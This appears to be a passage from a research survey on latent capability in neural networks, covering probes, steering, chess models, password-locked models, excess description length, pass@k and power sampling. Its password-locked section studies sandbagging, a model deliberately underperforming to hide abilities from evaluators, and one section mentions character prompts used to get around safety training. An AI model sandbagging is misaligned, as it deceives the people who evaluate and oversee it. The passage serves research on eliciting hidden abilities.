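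Codex, which had no assistant training, wrote better code when its prompt included correct examples. But the examples also show what the task is, so the improvement may not come from a more competent character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues list a more direct test from 2022, in which Lin and colleagues used a character called Professor Smith with GPT-2 and GPT-3. They include it among the studies they criticise for having no condition without a character, so we can't determine from it how much the character helped.

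## What a weak character's internal states still contain

When a weak character gives a wrong answer, researchers examine the network's output probabilities or internal states to find out whether it had worked out the right answer first. Sometimes they also change those states to see whether the answer improves.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities a model assigns with its answers to questions about English, as Hu and Frank did. For example, a researcher can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote those words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

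They tested six models (three sizes of Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words (such as whether an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked best, though the smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words better when instructed to. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less the models' answers agreed with their probabilities.

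Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a language model assigns to text as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Katzir, whom they cite, had rejected this distinction. He argued that the weights and the text determine the probabilities and that more time wouldn't improve them, so a failure is a failure of competence. Both of Hu and Levy's measurements are outputs of the same network given different texts, so it seems more accurate to say that they found a better way to test the model. They are still right that a model that fails a question about grammar may have learned the grammar.

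Probabilities are less useful for a weak character, because they too depend on the prompt. Suppose that after the story about Tom, aged six, the model gives "a hundred" 90% probability, "seventy" 3%, and "sixty" and "eighty" 0.1% each. The weights then distinguish the right answer, seventy, from its neighbours, even though Tom rarely gives it. But a network that imitated Tom more closely might give "seventy" no more probability than its neighbours. The researcher would then have to look at earlier stages of the computation.

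### Reading and changing internal states

As a network processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Let h be that list at some layer. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h and σ turns the result into a probability. The researcher fits w and b on examples with known labels, then tests the probe on new ones. Steering replaces h with

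h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction, such as the average difference between two kinds of text, and α sets the strength.

An accurate probe shows that the information is in the model's internal state, but the rest of the network may not use it. The information may also have been obvious from the input. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) trained a probe on the model's state just before it replied to predict which of three approaches would suit a person asking for advice. The probe was right 65.4% of the time, while the replies took the right approach only 30.8% of the time. But a probe on the input, before the network had processed it, reached 59.9%. Most of the first probe's advantage over the replies could therefore come from simple features of the request rather than from judgement the model failed to express.

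Steering tests whether a change to h affects behaviour, but a drop in performance is hard to interpret. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards an "educational" style lowered its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%. The paper attributes the drop more to the method of intervention than to the style. Model size may also matter. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models towards various character traits and scored their short answers from 0 to 1. The scores changed by an average of 0.172 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.021 in a 32-billion-parameter one. An improvement is better evidence than a decline, because damaging a computation rarely improves its answers.

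### A model that plays at the level of the game

Chess suits these methods unusually well because play can be measured in ways that have no equivalent for a six-year-old talking about boiling points. Players have Elo ratings, calculated from their results against other rated players, so a character's weakness can be specified as a number. Engines such as Stockfish can grade each move. A short program can determine whether a knight is attacking two pieces at once, which gives probes reliable labels.

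In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small GPT models on the records of 16 million online chess games. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, without being given the rules. The larger one, with 50 million weights in 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A probe could read the contents of a square from its internal states with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network of the same design.

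Knowing how good a player is helps predict their next move. Karvonen trained another probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using positions from the middle of their games. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network, so training the network added about 21 percentage points.

He then averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding or subtracting this "skill vector" changed how well the model played. The table shows the larger model's win rate, counting a draw as half a win, over 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300.

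| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The vector raised the win rate by a factor of 2.6 in games that started from randomised boards. Karvonen's explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players, so the model continues it with weak moves. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as weak. The moves already on record led the model to play like a novice without any instruction to do so.

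The vector is unlikely to have supplied the better moves, because it is the same few lists of 512 numbers at every move of every game and so carries no information about the position on the board. The model had to find the moves using what was already in its weights. Adding a constant list of numbers is also equivalent to changing a layer's bias terms, as nostalgebraist proposed, so the 43.2% measures latent competence. The model may not have recovered fully, but comparing this figure with 69.6% can't show whether it did, because randomised positions may be harder for it to play.

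In games from the standard starting position, adding the vector gained only 2.7 points, some of which may come from reporting the best of several settings, while subtracting it lost 57.7 points. Similarly, expert prompts raise performance much less than weak-character prompts lower it. Karvonen suggests a reason that fits janus's upper bound. The average game in the training data was played at a rating of 1690, which was above the model's own level, so in an ordinary game the model was already predicting players better than itself, and making the predicted player even stronger couldn't help much.

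Karvonen also found that the skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, while the board was easiest to decode from the middle or later layers. He suggested that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that the estimate affects the choice of move only near the end of the network. If so, a weak player's internal states might contain much of what a strong player needs.

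### One board at eleven ratings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and takes the players' rating as an input. The rating has eleven settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and affects how two transformer blocks combine information about the board. A final output layer, the same for every rating, then converts the resulting 1,024 numbers into a score for each move.

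Researchers wanted to know whether the chess model Maia-2 blunders at low skill settings because it represents less about the position or because it uses what it represents differently. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. From a database of online games, they kept 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest setting, switched to the best move at some higher setting, and never switched back.

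They then defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Many concern a threat on a particular square, where a piece has more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, in which one piece attacks two or more others, and pins, in which a piece shields its own king. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-skill move dealt with at least one concept that the low-skill move did not.

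For each concept and rating setting, Jiao and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the concept was present. Average accuracy was about 96% after both blocks, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only 0.57 points across the eleven settings. A probe trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest. So the states change with the rating, but a threat to the queen remains almost as easy to detect when Maia-2 is about to output a move that doesn't address it.

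This doesn't show that a good move could be recovered from the low-skill states. To test that, Jiao and colleagues retrained the output layer separately for each of 71 concepts that had enough positions, leaving everything before it unchanged. For every setting, the training target was the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting. They also tried steering, which amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. They identified these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move in positions it had not been trained on.

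| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The new moves were also better. At settings where Maia-2 had missed the best move, retraining reduced blunders from 52.5% of moves to 8.0%. Steering reduced them to 32.1% and barely changed the accuracy of the probes. Output layers trained only on states from the highest setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the improvement hardly depended on training with low-skill states.

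### What the recovered moves establish

Some of the contrast comes from how the positions were selected. The lowest band combines two settings, and the selection rule keeps only positions where Maia-2 misses the best move at the lower one. The 14.4% is therefore the average of 0% and about 29%. The gap would be smaller in ordinary positions, where weak and strong players often make the same move.

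Using Maia-2's own high-skill moves as targets has the advantage that the weights could already produce every move used in the retraining. It also means that the experiment reveals no new ability. At the highest setting Maia-2 finds the best move in all these positions, again because of the selection rule, so an evaluator who turned up the rating would learn more about the weights than one who retrained the output layer. The retraining does add evidence about how the weakness arises.

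That evidence is less direct than it seems from the 82.8%, because each output layer is trained and tested only on positions where the best move deals with that layer's concept, which already narrows down the best move. Of the 172 concepts, 128 are each a threat on a particular square. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move in every test position deals with that piece, for example by capturing it. An output layer could do fairly well by learning a fixed preference for captures on e5, whatever the low-skill states contain.

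Jiao and colleagues argue that a linear layer can only reweight what its input states already contain. But the layer also includes constant terms, which can favour a move whatever the states contain. They found that an output layer trained on one concept did badly on positions involving other concepts, usually worse than the unchanged model. They reasonably take this as evidence that retraining didn't teach better chess in general, but learned fixed preferences would also explain it. Steering has a similar problem, since the experimenter chooses which concept to amplify.

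Another useful control would be to train the same kind of output layer on the board information before the rating has any effect. If that layer also scored about 80%, the low-skill states might contain little more than a description of the board. If it scored much lower, those states would have to contain some of the analysis that leads to a strong move.

The 172 concepts also leave out much of what makes a player strong, because they all describe the current board and none requires looking several moves ahead. Maia-2's low-skill states could represent every threat and still lack the calculation that shows which one matters.

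Maia-2 is also not a language model. It receives the rating as a labelled input and has learned from millions of games what each rating implies, whereas a language model has to infer from a few words what Tom is likely to know. Jiao and colleagues say they have not shown that language models work the same way or that weak answers involve deliberate concealment.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

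Another chess study suggests that a network may compute differently when it imitates a strong player. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined Maia-3, a later model with eight layers and a rating input. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much each removal changed the score of a particular move.

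He then calculated the average depth of the heads that affected the move. If mₗ is the total effect of the heads in layer l, the average depth is

Σ l·mₗ / Σ mₗ.

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper by 0.52 layers for rook forks and 0.88 for knight forks. It increased at each of the 18 steps for all four piece types tested. An early head contributed about the same amount throughout, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700.

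Litman also found the shift for blunders, which become less likely as the rating rises. Their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so the shift isn't just a sign that the network has become surer of a good move. A second method, which tracks how early a move's score approaches its final value, gave a similar result without removing anything.

This complicates the account in *Playing Dumb*. If a strong player's moves depend on later computations that a weak player's don't, the weak player's states may be missing the results of those computations. But removing a head measures only how much its output affects the move. A late head might detect a fork at every rating and influence the choice only at high ones. Each fork in the main comparison was also Maia-3's top choice at every rating, so the extra depth wasn't needed to find it.

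An experimenter could copy the late heads' outputs from a high-rating run into a low-rating run on the same board. If the low-rating run then found moves it had missed, and probes could not detect the relevant information before the copying, the weak player had probably not done the computation. The weights would have the ability either way. Internal states come from a single run of the network, so information missing from a weak character's states may appear when the prompt specifies a different character.

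### What role-play does to a language model's sense of truth

The closest evidence from language models concerns facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model to play people with outdated beliefs, such as Charles Darwin. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to falsehoods the character would have believed and to falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible "aether" carries light.

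Llama always identified itself as the prompted character, but the prompts changed little about how the network represented truth. For all 15 characters tested, the probes rated falsehoods that the character believed as somewhat less false than other falsehoods. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character moved those falsehoods only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Training of the sort that makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations moved some falsehoods about historical atrocities 28% of the way.

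So when Llama as Darwin asserts something false, its internal states still mostly mark the statement as false. This fits the idea that Tom's answer about Everest needn't come from ignorance. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be tracking something merely related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The probes also test whether a network recognises a finished statement as false, which is easier than working out the right answer. A network could mark "water boils at a hundred degrees on Everest" as false without being able to calculate 71 °C.

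### Abilities that prompts reach late or never

In these experiments, a prompt or setting already brings out the stronger behaviour. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for abilities that ordinary prompts couldn't bring out. They used small image generators, which have no characters, so their results are only indirect evidence on this question.

Park and colleagues trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which it had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When they strengthened the part of the internal state that represents "blue", every run succeeded after about 6,000 steps. They found a similar gap with photographs of faces. Even after 2 million steps, the model did not produce women in hats when asked,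 but it did when they changed its internal states.

The intervention on the circles also failed on versions of the network from before about 6,000 training steps. An intervention that supplied the ability itself should have worked on those versions too, so testing early versions is a useful check on any claim that an intervention has revealed an ability. The methods of Karvonen and of Jiao and colleagues could be tested this way on chess networks from early in training.

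Park and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for a stronger blue than any of the normal instructions did. These prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the internal intervention. An evaluator with a wider set of prompts would therefore have found the ability without intervening on the network's internals. For these simple shapes, best elicited performance fell short of latent competence mainly because the first set of prompts was too narrow.

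### The default assistant as a direction

Researchers can locate characters in a large language model with the same methods that Karvonen used for skill. *The Assistant Axis* did this for its 275 character types in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each type, the researchers collected 1,200 replies and averaged the internal activity over those in which the model took on the role. They then looked for the directions along which the averages differed most.

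In all three models, the default assistant lay near one end of the main direction, close to consultants, reviewers and analysts, while ghosts and bards lay at the other end. The assistant axis is the default assistant's average activity minus the average over the other characters. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human life story. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it normally named its developer, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

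Distance from the assistant isn't the same as lack of skill. In some of the models, fools are far from the default, but so are poets and narcissists. The researchers also didn't test whether characters further along the axis answer fewer questions correctly, so the axis can't serve as a language model's version of the chess skill vector without further evidence.

In conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user, the models stayed near the default assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. An evaluator who tests only coding is therefore probably measuring something close to the default assistant throughout. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, but it was much harder to predict how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

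To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum value τ for the position along the axis. Writing v for the axis direction, they replaced the state h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If h·v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise, nothing changes. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used characters to get around safety training. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings improved them slightly.

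Those scores are the study's only measurements of capability, and they come from ordinary benchmark questions. They show that holding a model near its default does little harm to its performance on these tests. They don't show whether a model that has drifted becomes worse at mathematics, or whether moving it back would help. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, gives a reason not to assume it would. Steering Qwen 3 32B back along the axis restored its internal position, but the judged quality of its assistant-like behaviour did not recover.

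An evaluator could test this by giving the same mathematics problems at the start of a conversation and after 15 turns of therapy-like talk, with and without the minimum. A neutral conversation of equal length would show how much of any drop came from length alone. If the score fell only after the therapy-like talk and the minimum restored it, the drop would reflect the character speaking, and the model's weights could still produce the correct answers.

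## Recovering ability with small amounts of training or repeated sampling

An evaluator who suspects that a model can do more than it shows can train it briefly and test it again, or let it attempt each question many times. But a higher score is hard to interpret. When the hypothetical model from earlier rose from 72% to 84% after light fine-tuning, the extra 12 points could have come from ability that the default assistant wasn't using or from ability that the fine-tuning added. To measure how well these methods recover hidden abilities, researchers need a model that they know has one.

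### Models that need a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. For coding, they collected answers to the same problems from a strong model with 7 billion weights and a weak one with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the strong model to give its own answer when a password surrounded the problem and the weak model's answer when it didn't. Without the password, the resulting model performs like the weak one.

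A locked model resembles a network prompted to play a weak character, except that the experimenters know from its score with the password how well the same weights can perform. They try to recover the missing performance without using the password.

The design represents an auditor or developer trying to bring out abilities that a model may be hiding, perhaps by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. It doesn't cover developers who deliberately hide a model's abilities from auditors. The locked models have also learned only a fixed rule, so they can't show how a model might resist attempts to recover its abilities.

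Training on good demonstrations worked best. For writing code, solving competition mathematics and explaining bugs, training repeatedly on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because an MMLU answer is a single letter, which carries much less information than a whole program.

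Showing the locked model a correctly solved MMLU question in the prompt didn't help, because the experimenters had included one in its prompts while training it to answer badly. They didn't specifically try to block cleverer prompts, so the experiments don't show how much a determined prompter could have recovered.

Training on poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but stayed below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Anthropic had tested some dangerous capabilities of Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such tests.

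An evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can tell right answers from wrong ones can use expert iteration. The model writes 640 answers, the experimenters train it on the best 64, and they repeat this 50 times. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining bugs. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, which left few right answers to train on. If one answer in 10,000 is right, a batch of 640 has a 6% chance of containing any.

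Recovery also spread to tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, training it on demonstrations from one unlocked the other, and some abilities returned even when the experimenters had locked them with a different password. This is good evidence that the training restored abilities the model already had, since a few hundred Python programs are very unlikely to teach a model geometry.

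Fine-tuning may add only a superficial lock, which would make recovery look easier than it generally is. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a very small network from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions correctly only when given a password. Unlocking it took two to four times as much data as unlocking a network that had learned the functions first and then the lock, but the amount was still small. In the main experiments, the strong model had also practised the same task before the lock was added, so the hidden ability may have been unusually prominent and easy to recover.

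### Counting parameters and bits

An ordinary model has no password that shows how much ability there is to find. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how much training can change the model. The experimenters chose a few of the network's weights at random, trained only those, and measured how far this closed the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

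Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pre-trained and fully fine-tuned models' scores, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If the pre-trained model scored 40% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, the smaller number of parameters would raise the score to at most 60%, and the larger to 78%. A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task.

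A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about three lines of plain text. Training only these parameters can't teach the network a chemistry course, but it could add a fact or a short rule. Training that changes so few parameters is therefore unlikely to have taught the model the ability it now shows, but this is still possible.

The number of parameters is a limit on what training could have stored, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to estimate what it did store. Their measure starts from surprise. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 25% costs 2 bits and one with a probability of 80% costs 0.32. Let sᵢ be the surprise at training example i, measured just before the model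 trains on it, and let L be the average surprise at new questions once training is over. The excess description length is

EDL = (s₁ − L) + (s₂ − L) + … + (sₙ − L).

Suppose two models each give the right option on four-option questions a probability of 25% before training and 80% after training on 100 examples. Each model's loss then falls from 2 bits per question to 0.32. One model reaches 80% after the first example, so its EDL is 2 − 0.32, or about 1.7 bits. The other model's loss falls evenly over the 100 examples, so its EDL is about 84 bits. Both models finish with the same score, but the second gained about fifty times as much information from the examples. Donoway and colleagues would call the first case elicitation and the second teaching.

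A single example can improve performance a lot, perhaps because it shows what kind of answer the user wants. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one demonstration makes clear which to give. In the persona selection model, one training example similarly raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer.

Teaching a model a new ability often takes many examples because the ability has many parts. If a task depends on 20 unrelated facts and each example covers one of them at random, a model needs about 72 examples on average to see them all. Each new example can become more useful as the model gets closer to having seen all 20, so EDL per example can rise for a while before it falls. When a model already has the ability, EDL per example falls from the start.

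Donoway and colleagues report this difference in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. To test whether the measure responds to a model's history, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. A related task then showed the elicitation pattern instead of the teaching pattern, and required 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* finds the same two patterns in reading comprehension, science questions, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning.

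A low EDL suggests elicitation only if it is low relative to the improvement in performance. A model trained on random labels has an EDL close to zero, but it learns nothing that carries over to new questions. EDL also varies with the training method, and learning the answer format can inflate it early on, so Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the words of the answer. They analyze training on demonstrations and leave for later work reinforcement learning, where researchers disagree most about whether training elicits an ability or teaches it.

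### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has raised scores in mathematics and programming a great deal. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it lets models solve problems that their base models could not, and measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

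pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Evaluators usually sample more than k attempts and estimate pass@k from all of them, because a single set of k gives a noisy result. If c of n attempts are right, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one right answer in ten attempts, the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming and in mathematics with images, although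 there the starting models had already gone through some post-training. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model also solved, at least once, nearly every problem that a trained model solved. For two of these problems, Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's solutions were among the kinds the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

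A model sampled many times may get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by accident.

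### What a crossing of the curves means

Even with no guessing, pass@k compresses large differences in reliability. A 2% chance per attempt gives 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, at k = 256. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts therefore gets almost the same credit as one that always solves it. Here are two invented models that take a test of 100 problems:

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
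|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem 2% of the time | 2% | 99.4% |
| Always solves 90 problems, never the other 10 | 90% | 90% |

The curves cross, as they do in the study by Yue and colleagues. But training the first model until it performed like the second would make it reliable on 90 problems while removing only a small chance of solving 10, and hardly anyone would say that this lowered its ability in mathematics. The crossing does support the narrower claim that the first model could solve nearly all the problems if sampled enough times.

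Training can raise pass@k. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight model trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k tested, so the metric can detect new ability gained through training.

Their prompts may explain some of the base models' disadvantage at k = 1. Yue and colleagues gave them no worked examples, to keep the comparison even, and the models often produced badly formatted or meaningless replies. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a base model, reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised scores on a standard mathematics test, but that on harder problems the examples could limit how long the model reasoned. The developers therefore gave no examples on hard problems and evaluated the model using pass@k with many attempts, a practical use of the measure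 Yue and colleagues had used to test a theory.

### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) is the most direct reply to Yue and colleagues. It accepts that pass@256 falls during ordinary training but argues that this doesn't rule out new ability, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. The paper tracks the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. A sizeable share became solvable during training, including some on a benchmark that the training hadn't used. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Restricting the updates to the hardest training problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

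Some of the newly solvable problems could be due to chance. If the base model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it has about a 60% chance (0.998²⁵⁶) of failing all 256 attempts. The problem then counts as unsolvable, even though another 256 attempts with the same weights would solve it about 40% of the time. Giving the base model a second set of attempts would show how many of the gains were due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the restricted training, where the total went up.

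Other work is divided. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, typically from easier to harder, which could let a model eventually solve problems that it would never solve by chance at the start. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) instead concludes that reinforcement learning improves arithmetic by changing which outputs the model is likely to give, and leaves the network's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

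The claim that reinforcement learning never takes a model beyond its base now looks too strong. For the models tested, though, much of the benefit still seems to come from reliability. Those models are small by current standards and had fairly short training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained on a larger scale would overtake the base model at high k.

### Better answers from the same weights

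If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already write, choosing better among those solutions should produce much of the same gain without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the model. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely to be sampled.

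Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, a standard setting that applies the same power to each token separately. Suppose a model starts a solution with "factor" 40% of the time, always continuing the same way, and with "expand" 60% of the time, followed by one of two continuations, so that each "expand" solution has a total probability of 30%. With a power of two, lowering the temperature squares each token's probability, which gives "factor" a weight of 0.16 and "expand" 0.36, so the model favours "expand" even more. Power sampling squares the probability of each whole solution, which gives the "factor" solution a weight of 0.16 and the other two 0.09 each, so the most likely solution becomes more common than before. A token can be likely because many mediocre continuations follow it, and power sampling corrects for that.

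Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes part of an answer, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point in it. The software keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is under the model, and repeats this process before the model writes the next part. The method doesn't use the correct answer, and it produces only one final answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on tests of competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems.

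| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Reinforcement learning added 28.9 points in mathematics. Power sampling added 25.2 points without changing the weights, and lowering the temperature alone added 19.4. Someone who compared the trained model only with the base model at its ordinary temperature would therefore have credited training with many points that a lower temperature could supply.

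The programming comparison is less informative, particularly for another model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Power sampling beat reinforcement learning there by almost 60 points, but reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling also takes much more computation, generating nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the mathematics test.

Power sampling works only where the model's most likely solutions tend to be right. If a wrong solution is 30 times as likely as the right one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong one 810,000 times as likely. A problem that a model solves once in fifty attempts may well be like this, in which case power sampling would remove the success that pass@256 counts. This makes power sampling a better guide than pass@k to what someone who doesn't know the answer could get from the weights.

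### When many attempts count as a capability

Suppose a model makes 256 attempts at a problem, with a 2% chance of success each time. About five of its answers will be right. If the problem is to write a program that passes a set of tests, the user can run all 256 programs and keep one that works, so the model and the tests together can solve it almost every time. But if the model is diagnosing a patient, the user has 256 diagnoses and no way to tell which are right. A majority vote won't help if a wrong diagnosis comes up more often than the right one.

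Pass@k gives the score a user would get with a perfect checker, because the evaluator marks the attempts with an answer key. It is the right figure to report when the user will have such a checker, each attempt takes little time and money, and failures do no harm. Otherwise, it overstates what the user can get. The evaluator could then report the score of the single answer a realistic checker would select, such as a majority vote or a second model, and state how many attempts were used. Picking the best of 162 characters for each question is also pass@162, with a different prompt for each attempt.

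On Harding and Sharadin's account, which requires reliable success, a network alone would not have an ability that it shows 2% of the time. Yue and colleagues instead use pass@k to test whether a model can produce a solution at all. For this test, k has to stay within practical limits because, as they note, even random tokens, like those of the imaginary program UNIFORM, would eventually spell out a correct solution if k were astronomically large. At k = 256, a right answer with sound working is still good evidence that the weights can support the solution.

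### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

The amount of training data doesn't reliably separate eliciting an ability from teaching one, though it is the boundary people use most often. The Codex definition, for instance, allows fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used. But the password-locked model needed a few hundred MMLU questions to recover an ability it certainly had, while a single example can teach something new. If physicists defined a new unit of pressure after a model's training ended, one sentence giving its size in pascals could be enough for the model to answer every later question that uses the unit. Counting examples would wrongly class this as elicitation and the MMLU recovery as teaching.

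The same unit of pressure is also a problem for counting changed parameters. Its size takes perhaps 20 bits to state, so a handful of parameters could hold it, and its EDL would also be tiny. The number of parameters needed also depends on the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks by adjusting a few numbers, each of which shifts many weights at once. A small image network needed more of these numbers to sort pictures into 100 categories than into 10, although the network was almost the same size. A thousand trained parameters may therefore be plenty to teach an easy task but too few to elicit a hard one. Even training only a network's last layer can teach it something new. The retrained chess output layer, for example, may have learned a fixed preference for certain captures.

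If a model also improves on tasks that the training didn't cover, it is harder to explain the improvement as something the training taught. Such transfer was the best evidence in the password experiments, but it can mislead in both directions. A model could learn a new habit, such as checking each line of its working, and improve in algebra, physics and programming at once. And when Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from a subject outside the original lock, the hidden abilities mostly stayed hidden, which would have wrongly suggested that the models had nothing to recover.

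An evaluator can learn more by giving the same training to a network that lacks the ability, such as an early version of the same model. Park and colleagues did this when they tested their intervention on early versions of an image generator. If the early version improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability. This test would indicate that training taught the model the new unit of pressure, because an early version that could already convert units would learn it from the same sentence.

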